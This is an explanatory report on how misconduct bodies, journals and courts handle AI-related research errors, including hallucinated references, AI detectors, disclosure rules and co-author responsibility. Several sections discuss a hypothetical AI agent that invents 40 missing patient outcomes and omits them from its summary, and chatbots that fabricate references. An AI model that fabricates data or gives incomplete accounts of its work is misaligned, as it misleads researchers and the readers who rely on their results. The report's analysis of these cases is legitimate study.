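The Danish board calls every undisclosed invented reference fabrication, then considers blame and significance. The Norwegian commission considers significance in its first step, so a case can end before it considers blame. The two approaches would often lead to the same result. The Danish board would call the six references in the Norwegian case fabrication, but since it has excused 38 copied passages, it might well find six replaceable references minor and leave the matter to the institution.

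Bonde's case is harder to judge by the Norwegian test. The Danish board described both the passages and their references as fictitious. The Norwegian test would also treat the passages as clear fabrication if they made claims about earlier research that no real work supports, but Bonde might have been cleared if a real source could have supported each claim.

The use of AI had little effect on the boards' rulings. Bonde admitted using it. In the Norwegian cases, the commission found that nobody had clearly shown how the errors arose, and it ruled without settling the question. Authors are responsible for false references, whatever their cause. The cause matters mainly for deciding blame, because the Danish board expects researchers to know that AI tools invent things.

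### A dismissal in Sweden

Sweden's national misconduct board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026), the complaint alleged that her recent book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and showed other signs of AI use. Dignum disputed the allegation about the references.

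Expertise in AI matters only after a complainant has shown that the references are false. An expert could then hardly claim not to know about hallucinations. Other signs of AI use would not show that the references are false, since text written by a chatbot can be accurate.

With books, unlike journal articles, it can also be unclear whether the misconduct rules apply at all. Danish law covers only scientific products, which its drafters contrasted with popular science. Whether a work qualifies depends on its content and often on whether the author meant it for peer review. In February 2025, the Danish board turned away a complaint that a researcher had misrepresented the results of a clinical trial in a written statement to a public authority for use in a court case. The board held that the statement was not a scientific product. A chatbot's invented references in a similar document would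 presumably also fall outside the board's powers, however much harm they did in court.

### Would Bonde be guilty under US rules?

Although the Danish definitions follow the American model, Bonde would probably escape a federal finding in the United States, even if the Public Health Service had funded the work and Part 93 applied. It would not help Bonde that the manuscript was never published, because Part 93 covers manuscripts, as Ke's case shows.

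The main obstacle under Part 93 is the meaning of "data". The Danish board could rely on drafting history that calls for a broad reading, but Part 93 has no such instruction. Bonde's references were background to a historical study, so they would probably not count as data under ORI's August 2026 guidance. The case would go to the journal or the university as a breach of policy.

On the wider reading of Part 93, an investigator could call a fictitious passage a made-up result if it reported what a non-existent study had found. A committee would have to check whether each of the ten passages stated a finding or only made general remarks.

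The second dispute would be over Bonde's state of mind. The Danish board considered it enough that AI hallucination is a known problem, but ORI would need evidence that Bonde knew of it. Bonde's statement that this was a first use of AI in research would therefore be central. A committee could still infer knowledge, since chatbots were already in wide use when the case reached the Danish board in 2024. If Bonde had read the introduction, the name John Doe should have revealed the invented material, and submitting the manuscript anyway might amount to knowing misconduct. If Bonde had not read it, the committee would have to ask whether submitting unread AI text showed indifference to a risk that Bonde knew about. The evidence on state of mind could support a finding, but only if the committee first accepted that something in the introduction was data or a result.

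If an NSF grant had funded the work, the accuser could more easily prove state of mind, because NSF's test of recklessness is looser, but references still would not count as data. A university with a wider definition of misconduct, such as Northwestern, could avoid that obstacle.

The Norwegian authors would be even less likely to face a federal misconduct finding. Their references also served as background, and the commission found at most negligence, which is not enough for such a finding.

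### The postdoc in Copenhagen

The postdoc in the hypothetical case would be worse off in Denmark. Forty invented patient outcomes count as data under any definition, and one outcome in five is too large a share to be minor. The only dispute would be whether the postdoc had taken enough care.

A postdoc who only skimmed the agent's summary might avoid a US finding by showing they did not know that agents invent values. That would be a weak defence in Denmark, where the board treats the problem as generally known. Being new to AI would probably not help much either, since it did not excuse Bonde, and the Norwegian commission refused to lower its demands for a doctoral candidate. The better defence is the one that worked in the grant case. A postdoc who had done every check the institution required and relied on someone else for the analysis could argue that missing the invented values was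 not gross negligence.

The supervisor would face the stricter standard that Norway applies to supervisors who are also authors. The Norwegian commission expects more vigilance where the breach is more serious, and inventing outcomes is far more serious than citing six false references. It also makes some allowance for errors that look genuine, and 40 plausible numbers in a spreadsheet are harder to notice than a paper that does not exist. The ruling on the supervisor might therefore depend on whether anyone had mentioned the 40 blanks.

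## Disclosure and proof of how AI was used

The Norwegian commission ruled on six false references without determining how they arose. An American committee can rarely do the same, because it must decide whether the researcher was at least reckless. That usually depends on what the AI tool produced and what the researcher saw before submitting the work.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) describes an ideal in which a reviewer can follow a questioned image or result back to its source data. In the invented case, the trail runs from the published table to the postdoc's analysis file, then to the agent's output, and then to the original file with its 40 blanks. A complete trail would prove that the agent made up the outcomes, but the committee would also need messages, drafts and interviews to determine whether the postdoc knew.

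### Where the evidence is and how it gets lost

| Evidence | Where it usually is | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and chat logs | The AI company's servers, under a personal or university account | What the person asked for and what the tool returned | The user deletes the chat, the service does not keep it, or the account closes |
| Agent logs and intermediate files | The computer or cloud workspace where the agent ran | Which step changed the data | A later run overwrites them, or someone clears the workspace |
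| File versions | Laptops, shared drives, email, journal submission systems | When a value or sentence first appeared | Someone saves over the old version or copies it without its metadata |
| Purchase and instrument records | Purchasing offices, shared facilities, the instruments | Whether an experiment took place | The laboratory replaces the instrument or clears its storage |
| Interviews | The committee's transcripts | What people knew, and whether their accounts fit the records | Memories fade, people leave or refuse to talk |

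Prompts are the most direct evidence of who did what. A prompt requesting 40 plausible values would show that the postdoc asked for fake data, while a request to clean the file would be consistent with an honest mistake.

Part 93 does not mention chat logs. Its definition of the research record covers electronic data and results, and its non-exhaustive examples include online content and reports of laboratory meetings. A chat in which a tool generated patients' outcomes seems to fit this definition, but one in which it only polished the English fits poorly. The university can collect both, because it must secure research records "and other evidence". However, the rule that treats a refusal to hand over records as evidence of misconduct covers research records, so a researcher who withholds a chat about wording may have a good argument that the rule does not apply.

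Whether the university can reach a log depends heavily on whose account it is in. In spring 2026 Dartmouth College put everyone on campus into one group on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Members with access to a shared project can draw on the prompts and files that others have uploaded to it, according to the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2026). A university can search an account it runs, but only the researcher and the company can open a personal one, and most researchers seem to work outside university systems. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, in which 68% used chatbots on the open web for their research and only 36% kept a record of their AI use.

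The consulting firm Ankura says evidence may also be in browser sessions, personal devices and collaborative applications. It points out that ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI does not specify which AI materials anyone should keep. The University of Arizona tells its staff to keep copies of all chat logs with their other research records. Some reformers would require this everywhere.

Under the guidance on research records, a copy is acceptable if it has substantially the same value as evidence as the original, so it must keep the file structure and metadata. ORI wants raw data files, "not just a screenshot". By the same reasoning, a chat pasted into a Word document is poor evidence because anyone can edit it. An export from the AI company or the university's administrator is better. ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), written for people who run clinical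 trials, advises institutions to decide in advance how they will authenticate copies of data held in the cloud.

ORI wants the university to document who has custody of the records it secures, and Part 93 requires the university to keep them for seven years after the case ends. This doesn't help if the chat disappeared before anyone made an allegation. Misconduct cases often concern work that is several years old, as Fernández's did.

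Purchase and instrument records are an older kind of evidence that AI has made more useful. A generated western blot may contain no visible flaw, but a laboratory that never bought the antibody probably never ran the experiment. Ohio State's *Sequestration and Retention of Records* lists equipment use logs and laboratory procurement records among the records its investigators may secure. According to the University of Arizona, ORI also mentions facility access logs and the intermediate files researchers create when preparing a figure. Such records could settle a dispute like the one over the Lanzhou paper, where a chatbot's watermark does not show whether anybody took the measurements.

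They are much less useful when an agent did the whole project on a computer, because nothing had to be bought or booked. In the hypothetical case, the patients' hospital files would serve the same purpose. If these contain no outcome for the 40 patients, the published values are false, whatever the agent's log shows. ORI recommends that universities consult their lawyers before taking such files, because privacy laws may protect the files.

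Drafts and interviews are more relevant to what the postdoc knew. A draft that reports 160 patients, followed by one that reports 200, would show that somebody noticed the change and rewrote the sentence. Colleagues might remember whether anyone mentioned the blanks at a meeting. The committee could also run the same agent on the original file. If the agent filled the gaps again, the postdoc's account would be more believable. If it did not, that would prove little, because these tools' output varies between runs and companies often replace their models.

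### What a detector's output is worth

AI detectors estimate whether a person or an AI tool produced a text or image. ORI wants committees to consider whether the evidence proves misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". Ankura reads this to mean that a detector can give investigators a lead but cannot be the sole basis for a finding. The committee still has to determine whether the researchers did the work as reported, and the guidance sets no accuracy threshold above which a detector would be enough.

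Measured error rates vary widely by tool and type of material. The text detector Pangram had a "near-zero error rate" in an October 2025 University of Chicago audit, according to The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026). Image detectors do far worse, as the tests on western blots showed. Accuracy on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI may also not carry over to papers that a person drafted and a chatbot revised, which are probably more common.

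If few papers are AI-written, most of the papers that even a fairly accurate detector flags can be false positives. Suppose a journal screens 1,000 papers with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 10 of the papers are AI-written, the detector would flag about 9 of them, along with about 20 of the other 990.

| | 100 papers are AI-written | 10 papers are AI-written |
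|---|---|---|
| AI-written papers flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Other papers flagged | 18 of 900 | About 20 of 990 |
| All flagged papers | 108 | About 29 |
| Share of flagged papers that are innocent | 17% | 69% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but one in six flagged authors is innocent in the first column and more than two in three are in the second. To bring the innocent share below 5% in the second column, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one paper in 2,100. The free detector in Gosselin's report would do worse. It caught 46 of 48 fake blots but also flagged 22 of 48 genuine ones, so if 100 blots in 1,000 were fake, about 81% of those it flagged would be genuine.

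In the first column, a flagged paper is 83% likely to be AI-written, which is above the more-likely-than-not standard for a misconduct finding. But nobody at the journal knows which column applies, because the screening was supposed to reveal the share of AI-written papers. More importantly, AI writing is not in itself misconduct, and a detector cannot show whether the data are real or what the author knew.

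The calculation applies to screening, where the journal has no other reason to suspect any particular author. If a colleague has already found the agent's log, the suspicion is strong before anyone runs a detector. But journals increasingly screen submissions, and *Guidance Needed for Using Artificial Intelligence to Screen Journal Submissions for Misconduct* (2025) warns that this can increase the number of unsubstantiated allegations. It calls for careful review of every case the software flags. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If both react to the same plain, formulaic style, they will flag the same innocent people.

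### What disclosure protects against

In a May 2026 post, NIH asks researchers to describe their use of AI tools in applications, manuscripts and presentations, including in the methods, so that others can reproduce the work. NIH also says it does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices.

ORI accepts that disclosure may support a respondent's defence. A researcher who described the tool openly is less likely to have meant to deceive anyone. A specific description can also prevent the falsehood, as it would have if the postdoc's paper had explained how the agent estimated the 40 missing outcomes.

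A vague disclosure neither informs readers nor protects the researcher. Suppose the paper had said only that an AI agent cleaned the data. That would be true, but readers would still believe that 200 patients had complete outcomes. The disclosure might even hurt the postdoc by proving that they knew an agent had handled the file.

Partly for this reason, ORI does not treat disclosure as a safe harbour, a step that guarantees protection. According to the University of Arizona, using AI in a way that departs from the field's accepted practices may be evidence of misconduct even if the researcher discloses it. Otherwise, a researcher could excuse any misuse of AI with one line in the acknowledgements. Still, data that a paper plainly labels as artificial can hardly count as fabricated, so this rule probably matters mostly for partial or inaccurate disclosures and for plagiarism, which naming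 the tool does not excuse.

In *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication* (2026), Resnik and Hosseini proposed a scheme for deciding what to disclose. The University of Arizona offers it to its researchers as a reference.

| Disclosure | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Forming hypotheses; designing or conducting experiments; drafting, summarising, translating or significantly revising text; collecting, analysing or visualising data; extracting data for a literature review; generating synthetic data or images |
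| Optional | Correcting grammar, spelling or organisation; finding references or checking their relevance; brainstorming; getting feedback on existing ideas, text or code |
| Unnecessary | Suggesting words or phrases for an existing sentence; AI built into a larger system that generates no content and makes no research decisions; organising a project's files |

The scheme handles the invented case easily, because the agent collected, cleaned and analysed data. It works less well for references, because authors who use a chatbot to find them can choose whether to disclose it, although many hallucinated references probably get into papers this way. A disclosure would help editors decide which reference lists to check, although it would not correct a false reference, and authors should still look up every work they cite.

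Correcting the organisation of a text (disclosure optional) is also hard to distinguish from significantly revising it (disclosure mandatory), especially when an author asks for many small changes. ORI avoids this problem with a broader recommendation that researchers identify any generative AI tools they used during research and in preparing manuscripts and grant applications. The University of Arizona therefore advises its researchers to disclose when in doubt.

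In the Oxford University Press survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and 44% feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Heaton quotes one respondent who tries to "make sure my AI use is undetectable" because there are no clear rules. The publisher has since updated its guidelines, which expect authors to be open about "any significant use" of AI tools, but that wording still leaves some doubt about what to disclose.

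These answers make a missing disclosure weaker evidence of fraud. If three in four researchers do not know what to disclose, a missing statement often reflects confusion or embarrassment about using AI rather than false data. The omission is stronger evidence when the rule was clear and the researcher had been told about it.

### Dartmouth's provost

In autumn 2026, a Dartmouth committee judging a senior academic's use of AI chose not to use AI detectors. In August, Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist and the college's provost (its chief academic officer), published a column in *The Washington Post* about AI cheating at universities.

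The case began on 26 August, when the news outlet Semafor reported the results of running guest columns from major newspapers through Pangram, an AI detector. The student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, gives Schnell's score as "100% AI-written", while Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, gives it as at least 80%. *The Dartmouth* then tested Schnell's other publications and found a median score of 96% for those from 2026. It also tested work from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, which Pangram classed as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). This control makes it less likely that Pangram was reacting to Schnell's natural style. Schnell replied that he used AI for copyediting and clarity, and that it did not replace his judgment.

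Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, convened a committee of five on 25 September and asked for answers within four weeks. *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), dated 27 October, describes the committee's method. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining in July 2025, too many to review in that time. The committee concentrated on those where the publisher had a rule on AI, college records or Schnell's own messages showed AI use, and the disclosure was missing or incomplete.

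The committee's best evidence came from Schnell's account on the college's Claude system. While revising a paper on chemical kinetics for the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, he uploaded the manuscript and told Claude to make the corrections. He also asked it to act as a referee and to adjust a figure. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures. The journal's publisher required authors to disclose such use, but the paper did not disclose it.

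The committee could also check Schnell's later statements against the logs. He told the president that the publisher began asking for disclosure in 2025 and that he had relied on earlier author instructions. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On 6 October he wrote to the journal to disclose his use of ChatGPT, but he did not mention Claude.

Some of the same prompts count in Schnell's favour. He asked Claude to report its changes so that he could look at them, and he mentioned correcting the introduction himself. These prompts suggest he was supervising the tool, which matters if the accusation is that nobody checked the work, but they did not rebut the charge that he had failed to disclose his use of it.

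Schnell gave the committee his college laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, and he did not make himself available for an interview at the time it requested. The committee warned in its report that information he withheld might have changed its findings. Its method also could not have cleared him, because he could have used a private account heavily even if his college account was empty. The two violations in at least 30 publications can't be treated as a rate, because the committee had selected the pieces with the most evidence.

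The committee found that Schnell had "used AI to meaningfully alter his writing", had broken the disclosure rules of the journal and the newspaper, and had not been forthcoming. It also found that he fell short of three college conduct policies. Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), the president's letter of 28 October, announced that Schnell had decided to resign and leave the college. He was due to face a no-confidence vote less than two weeks later.

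The committee made no finding of research misconduct. It was not following the college's procedures for complaints, recommended no discipline, and did not accuse Schnell in its summary of inventing data or copying anyone. According to The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026), critics still thought the outcome unfair because Dartmouth lacked clear rules, and one scholar asked, "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west". The objection has some force against the finding on college policies, which set general standards of honesty and professionalism, but much less against the finding on the journal, whose publisher had a written rule that was at least three years old.

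### Three Dutch students

Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* reports that in summer 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for education disputes in the Netherlands, ruled on three cases of alleged AI fraud by students. Examination rules differ from research misconduct rules, but the court had to settle the same sort of factual dispute. It required proof of fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", a far higher standard than the American one for researchers.

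A marketing student at the University of Groningen submitted a thesis whose reference list contained AI-generated errors. He admitted at once that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list after finishing it, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The examination board still found fraud, because three references in the main text were missing from the list and the board assumed that AI had made them up too. The judge searched for the three sources online and found a matching work for each, by the right author and from the right year. The judge held that the student had been careless and that the proper response was a lower grade.

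The second student, at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, lost her case. Her master's programme allowed AI only if students submitted a statement listing their prompts and what they had used from the answers. She submitted no statement for one assignment and an incomplete one for another, and ChatGPT had compiled both bibliographies and invented some of the entries. She said the main text was accurate, but the judge regarded the bibliography as a full part of the work, so having AI create it was different from having AI rearrange it. Because the disclosure rule was specific, her omission was easy to prove and she had little excuse for it.

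The third student, at Maastricht, denied using AI. Several of her weekly literature reviews had wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She blamed lack of time, a poor internet connection and dyslexia, and said she had worked from memory and incomplete notes. The judge did not find the errors in those notes. There was no conclusive evidence, but the judge considered fraud the best explanation and ruled against the student too.

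This last ruling is the most debatable. The best explanation on offer is not proved beyond reasonable doubt unless the judge has ruled out the others. Errors that arose from memory would not necessarily appear in the notes, but she had offered the notes to show how the errors arose, and they did not.

Old files settled both disputes about how the errors arose. An earlier version supported the Groningen student's account, but the Maastricht student's notes did not support hers. A postdoc who had lost the agent's log could use the same kind of evidence. The original spreadsheet, dated before the agent ran and with 40 cells still blank, would show that the values were added later, but not who or what added them. An email sending the file to the agent for cleaning would help narrow that down.

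In an American proceeding, the missing log would often hurt the university's case more than the postdoc's, because the university must prove recklessness even when the postdoc claims honest error. Without the log, the committee cannot show that there was an entry for the postdoc to read. The missing log would hurt the postdoc more if they knowingly deleted it after learning of the allegation, because the deletion would itself be evidence of misconduct.

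## Authors, co-authors and AI systems under journal rules

Journals treat an author's signature as a promise about the whole paper, including whatever an AI tool contributed. In the invented case, the journal that published the paper can therefore mostly skip the question of whether the postdoc read the agent's log, which a university committee may spend months working out.

### Whoever signs answers for everything

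In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, COPE stated that authors are "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including the parts that an AI tool produced, and are "thus liable for any breach of publication ethics" (COPE, 2023). "Liable" here means that the journal may act against them, not that they owe anyone money. COPE also requires authors who use AI to write text, make images, or collect or analyse data to name the tool in the paper and explain how they used it.

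The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the authorship rules that many medical journals follow. The Norwegian commission relied on the same rules under their older name, the Vancouver recommendations. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires people to check AI output because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased.

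Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should carefully review and edit what an AI tool produces and give full citations for quoted material. They should be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, so they cannot cite a chatbot's summary of a clinical trial in place of the trial itself.

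Journal rules on plagiarism differ from misconduct law. Under Part 93, a university must prove that a researcher copied someone's work and was at least reckless in doing so. Under ICMJE's rule, the author vouches that nothing is copied. A researcher who searched for matching text, found none and still published another team's paragraph has probably not committed misconduct. The assurance to the journal was still false, and the journal can enforce accountability by correcting the paper without establishing fault, leaving universities and ORI to decide culpability.

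ICMJE requires authors to be accountable for all aspects of a work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. An innocent person can carry out this demanding duty. The postdoc does so by reporting the 40 made-up outcomes, handing over the files and asking for a correction.

Fault becomes relevant again when authors don't disclose AI use. ICMJE warns that journals may treat this as misconduct "in some circumstances", while ORI accepts it only as possible evidence of misconduct.

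### Corrections, retractions and bans

A correction is the mildest remedy and suits a paper with one or two false references that support nothing important. A retraction is for errors that invalidate the findings. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, a summary by an editing company, describes a middle course for honest errors that require major corrections but leave the science valid. The journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version, which ICMJE now calls "retraction with republication". The earlier term, "replacement", made it less obvious that the journal had withdrawn the original.

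The authors in the hypothetical case could rerun their analysis on the 160 patients with observed outcomes. If the main result held, they might ask for republication. But republication is for honest errors, so the editor would have to judge whether the postdoc was honest, or wait for the university to do so.

Bans are harsher, and the best-known one comes from the preprint server arXiv. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would lose access for a year if they submitted papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI output. According to The Next Web, no major preprint platform had previously set a formal penalty for this. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv regards the ban as stricter enforcement of its existing standards.

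Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include hallucinated references and a leftover AI-generated instruction to replace placeholder figures with genuine results. A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. After the year's suspension, arXiv may ask the author for work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, a condition it typically lifts after three such submissions.

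That is a heavy penalty in fields where researchers read new work on arXiv first, and arXiv does not have to show that the author knew of the error. The penalty is easiest to justify for leftover comments, because somebody who submits a paper with an instruction to insert the real numbers has evidently not read it. A hallucinated reference is weaker evidence, because it can look ordinary and people also garble references without AI. If arXiv applies the word "incontrovertible" strictly, it will mostly catch crude cases.

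Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson partly agrees, saying that detection tools take a lot of work to test and build into arXiv's system, and that they soon go out of date as AI models change and authors adapt.

A bigger weakness is that the ban covers only problems visible in the paper, and 40 invented outcomes look the same as 40 real ones. An author could be banned for a year over one careless citation, while another whose agent made up a fifth of the data would face no penalty until somebody found the log. Any rule based on the paper alone has this problem, which is one reason journals still need universities to investigate.

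### The University of Hong Kong paper

A case from Hong Kong shows who can face consequences when one of several co-authors uses an AI tool. *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai, Yip and colleagues, 2025) linked the city's low birth rate to pressures including unaffordable housing and inflexible jobs. The first of its six authors, Yiming Bai, was a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong. Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean there, was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal on the others' behalf.

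The journal *China Population and Development Studies* accepted the paper on 11 September 2025, a day after its last revision, and published it in October. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). Yip apologised on behalf of himself and Bai. According to VnExpress's *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*, Yip said that Bai had used AI to help with the references without verifying them, and that he himself learned of this only after the allegations spread online.

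Supervisors can often fairly say that they could not have noticed a false reference, but that was harder for Yip to say. According to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*, one of the disputed references named him as a co-author, and the article was not in the journal issue cited. Few people were better placed to spot that the reference was false.

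The journal first defended the paper in a notice, quoted by The Standard, which said the errors did not affect the conclusions because "the core argument chain is independent of reference issues". The Norwegian commission reasoned similarly about its six references. The publisher, Springer Nature, then added an editor's note dated 14 November. According to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*, the note said the journal was investigating the references under COPE's guidelines. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December at Yip's request.

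Two days later, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025), the university announced its own findings that AI had generated some of the non-existent references and that the student had not disclosed this. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of the faculty and the university. The student faced disciplinary procedures. RTHK mentions no measures against the other four authors.

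The retraction affected all six authors, but only two faced personal consequences, which seems defensible. The university blamed the student for the undisclosed AI references and did not accuse Yip of knowing about them. Yip lost positions of trust in research oversight, a proportionate response for a professor who had signed a paper with 20 false references and missed one that carried his own name. Under Part 93, neither may have faced a federal finding. References in a study of birth rates are mostly background, not data, and Yip's account, if true, leaves little evidence that he knew of the risk.

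### How far co-authors answer for each other

Journals hold authors jointly responsible because, if each author answered only for their own part, nobody would be responsible for some errors. That happened with the Danish grant application, where a consultancy wrote the introduction and the researchers who had reviewed it were cleared. Joint responsibility also gives every author a reason to ask the others which tools they used.

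The objection to joint responsibility is that it can punish people for failing to make checks they had no means of making. Modern papers combine skills that no single author has, so a clinician cannot check a statistician's code. A doctoral student can hardly demand to see a professor's chat logs.

arXiv's practice accepts the principle and then limits it. It typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they agreed to be on the paper. Sigurðsson calls adding somebody without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct", which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution. Nor would arXiv suspend every member of a physics collaboration with thousands of authors. It would leave the collaboration to identify and sanction whoever posted the paper without clearance, though it might suspend that person as well. This is sensible for thousands of authors and unnecessary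 for three. Where a paper with 60 authors falls is unclear.

Under the Office of Research Integrity's guidance on respondents in misconduct proceedings, each person's notice may include only the allegations specific to them, so being a co-author is not itself an allegation. The guidance has no special rule for supervisors, who can be culpable for what they let into a paper only on the same terms as any other author. Those terms now include knowing of the risk.

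Suppose the invented paper had a third author, a clinician who recruited the 200 patients and never saw the analysis. The journal would expect the clinician to help establish what happened, and a retraction would name all three authors. The clinician could also face a misconduct finding, despite having had nothing to do with the agent, if they knew that 40 of the patients never returned. A clinician who followed the patients may well have known this, and the paper reports complete data on all 200. Anyone who knew about the 40 and read that sentence had reason to object, whether or not they had heard of AI agents. A clinician who read it and signed anyway could be in more trouble than the postdoc. One who signed without reading was careless, and perhaps reckless if they knew that the others tended to gloss over missing data.

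Co-authors can start correcting a paper before the proceeding ends, and the university may tell them about the proceeding in confidence. If the authors work at different universities, one university can lead a joint proceeding and gather evidence from the others. If a respondent moves abroad or stops replying, the university may still decide the case on the evidence it has.

Clearing a co-author's name is hard. The US Office of Research Integrity recommends asking researchers cleared of misconduct whether they want a public announcement, since some would prefer silence. Either way, a retraction notice stays attached to every name on the paper.

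### When editors fail

Robert Davison, a professor of information systems at City University of Hong Kong, told The Star that AI policies depend on editors, who must carefully check reference lists. About a third of the fertility paper's references appeared not to exist, so its editors evidently did not check them or checked them badly.

Editors can also be at fault as authors. In May 2026 the two co-editors and the deputy editor of a higher education journal published an editorial on attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references cited non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or inaccurate author names, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. Chatbots often make this mistake, but this alone does not prove that anyone used one.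 Under the journals' own principle, the people who signed the editorial are responsible for its references whether or not they used a chatbot.

Editors normally decide what happens to a paper with false references, but in this case the editors had written the paper, so the publisher, Taylor & Francis, took over the investigation. A large publisher with its own integrity staff can do this, but a small journal run by a university department may have nobody above its editors.

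COPE and ICMJE treat editors' responsibilities more loosely than authors'. ICMJE asks editors to be open about their own use of AI, and not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. But neither COPE's statement nor ICMJE's principles penalize editors for accepting a paper full of false references. This is reasonable in some ways, because the editor did not make the false claim, and looking up 61 references at a minute or two each would take one to two hours, in a job that many academics do unpaid. But software can do a first pass, and an editor who skips even that is relying entirely on authors who may not have checked either.

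### Could an AI system be an author?

COPE and ICMJE both bar AI tools from authorship because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. ICMJE specifies responsibility for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. COPE adds that a tool has no legal standing, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

**An AI system cannot answer for the work.** Taken literally, this claim is getting harder to defend, because a modern agent can explain its analysis on request and can often find and fix an error in it. But the explanation may not match what happened. The agent in the invented case left the made-up values out of its summary, and most of the agents' papers that Lee and colleagues examined did not match the work behind them. The company may also have withdrawn the model by the time a reader writes in. An author can still be there in five years to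 answer questions and has reasons to want the answers to be right, but current AI tools give readers neither assurance.

Nobody can punish an AI model. arXiv could refuse papers that list a particular model, but as far as anyone knows, the model would lose no job, grant or reputation that it cares about. The refusal would instead harm its users and the company that makes it. It would be like a laboratory no longer using a faulty instrument, which protects the laboratory's results without punishing the instrument.

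**It cannot hold interests.** This is the weakest of the three in principle, because lawmakers gave companies legal standing and could in theory give it to AI systems. For now, COPE is right about the law. An author should also be able to declare conflicts of interest, and a model that assesses its maker's products has an obvious conflict that someone should declare.

The philosopher Robert Pennock seems to regard the ban on AI authorship as provisional. His 2024 essay in the magazine American Scientist, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, is subtitled "Why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor". Pennock starts with a chatbot that corrects typing errors, which raises no question of authorship. He then imagines one that summarises the literature, and finally one that analyses the author's data and writes them up. The case for giving the tool credit grows at each step, but the case for holding it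 responsible does not, because doing more of the work does not make the tool any easier to question or punish.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a person is not necessarily responsible when an AI system cannot be. People are usually responsible for a machine because they can control it or predict what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot bear the blame itself. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

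If the postdoc in the hypothetical case was inexperienced and honest, it is hard to identify anyone who did wrong, even though a false paper exists. The agent made up the data, the postdoc did not know that agents do this, and the company presumably did not want it to happen.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance. The postdoc could have known that agents sometimes invent missing data, though not which 40 patients would get invented outcomes. The federal definition of recklessness relies on the same principle, since it concerns a known risk. This reply narrows the gap as knowledge of AI errors spreads, but does not close it, because there will always be people who did not know and new kinds of failure.

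Another reply is that people can take on responsibility without having control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend stops paying, even though they did nothing wrong. Authors take on a similar responsibility when they sign a paper. Crawford, Purvis and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, make this a condition of publishing in their education journal, where accountability cannot pass from the named authors to anyone or anything else. This is the best defence of the journals' method, and it answers Matthias as far as accountability goes, because somebody always has to explain the paper and correct it.

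An author's guarantee means little if the author doesn't know what they are guaranteeing. It was well within the postdoc's power to check 20 patients against the hospital files, but checking weeks of work by an agent that ran hundreds of analyses may be beyond anyone. If researchers routinely sign such papers, readers will still have someone to contact, but they will no longer be able to take a signature as evidence that a person has checked the work. Crawford and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also forbidding AI from generating a manuscript's substantive scholarly contribution, a limit that many researchers would now find hard to accept.

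The gap in blame may matter little in any single case, but it matters more across thousands. Science has always produced false results for which nobody was to blame, from contaminated samples to faulty instruments, and US rules deliberately exclude honest error from misconduct. But punishment cannot deter much if nobody is to blame for most false results. On the evidence so far, the gap is real but narrower than Matthias feared, since most researchers now know that these tools produce false information.

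### Claude, OpenAI and the mathematicians

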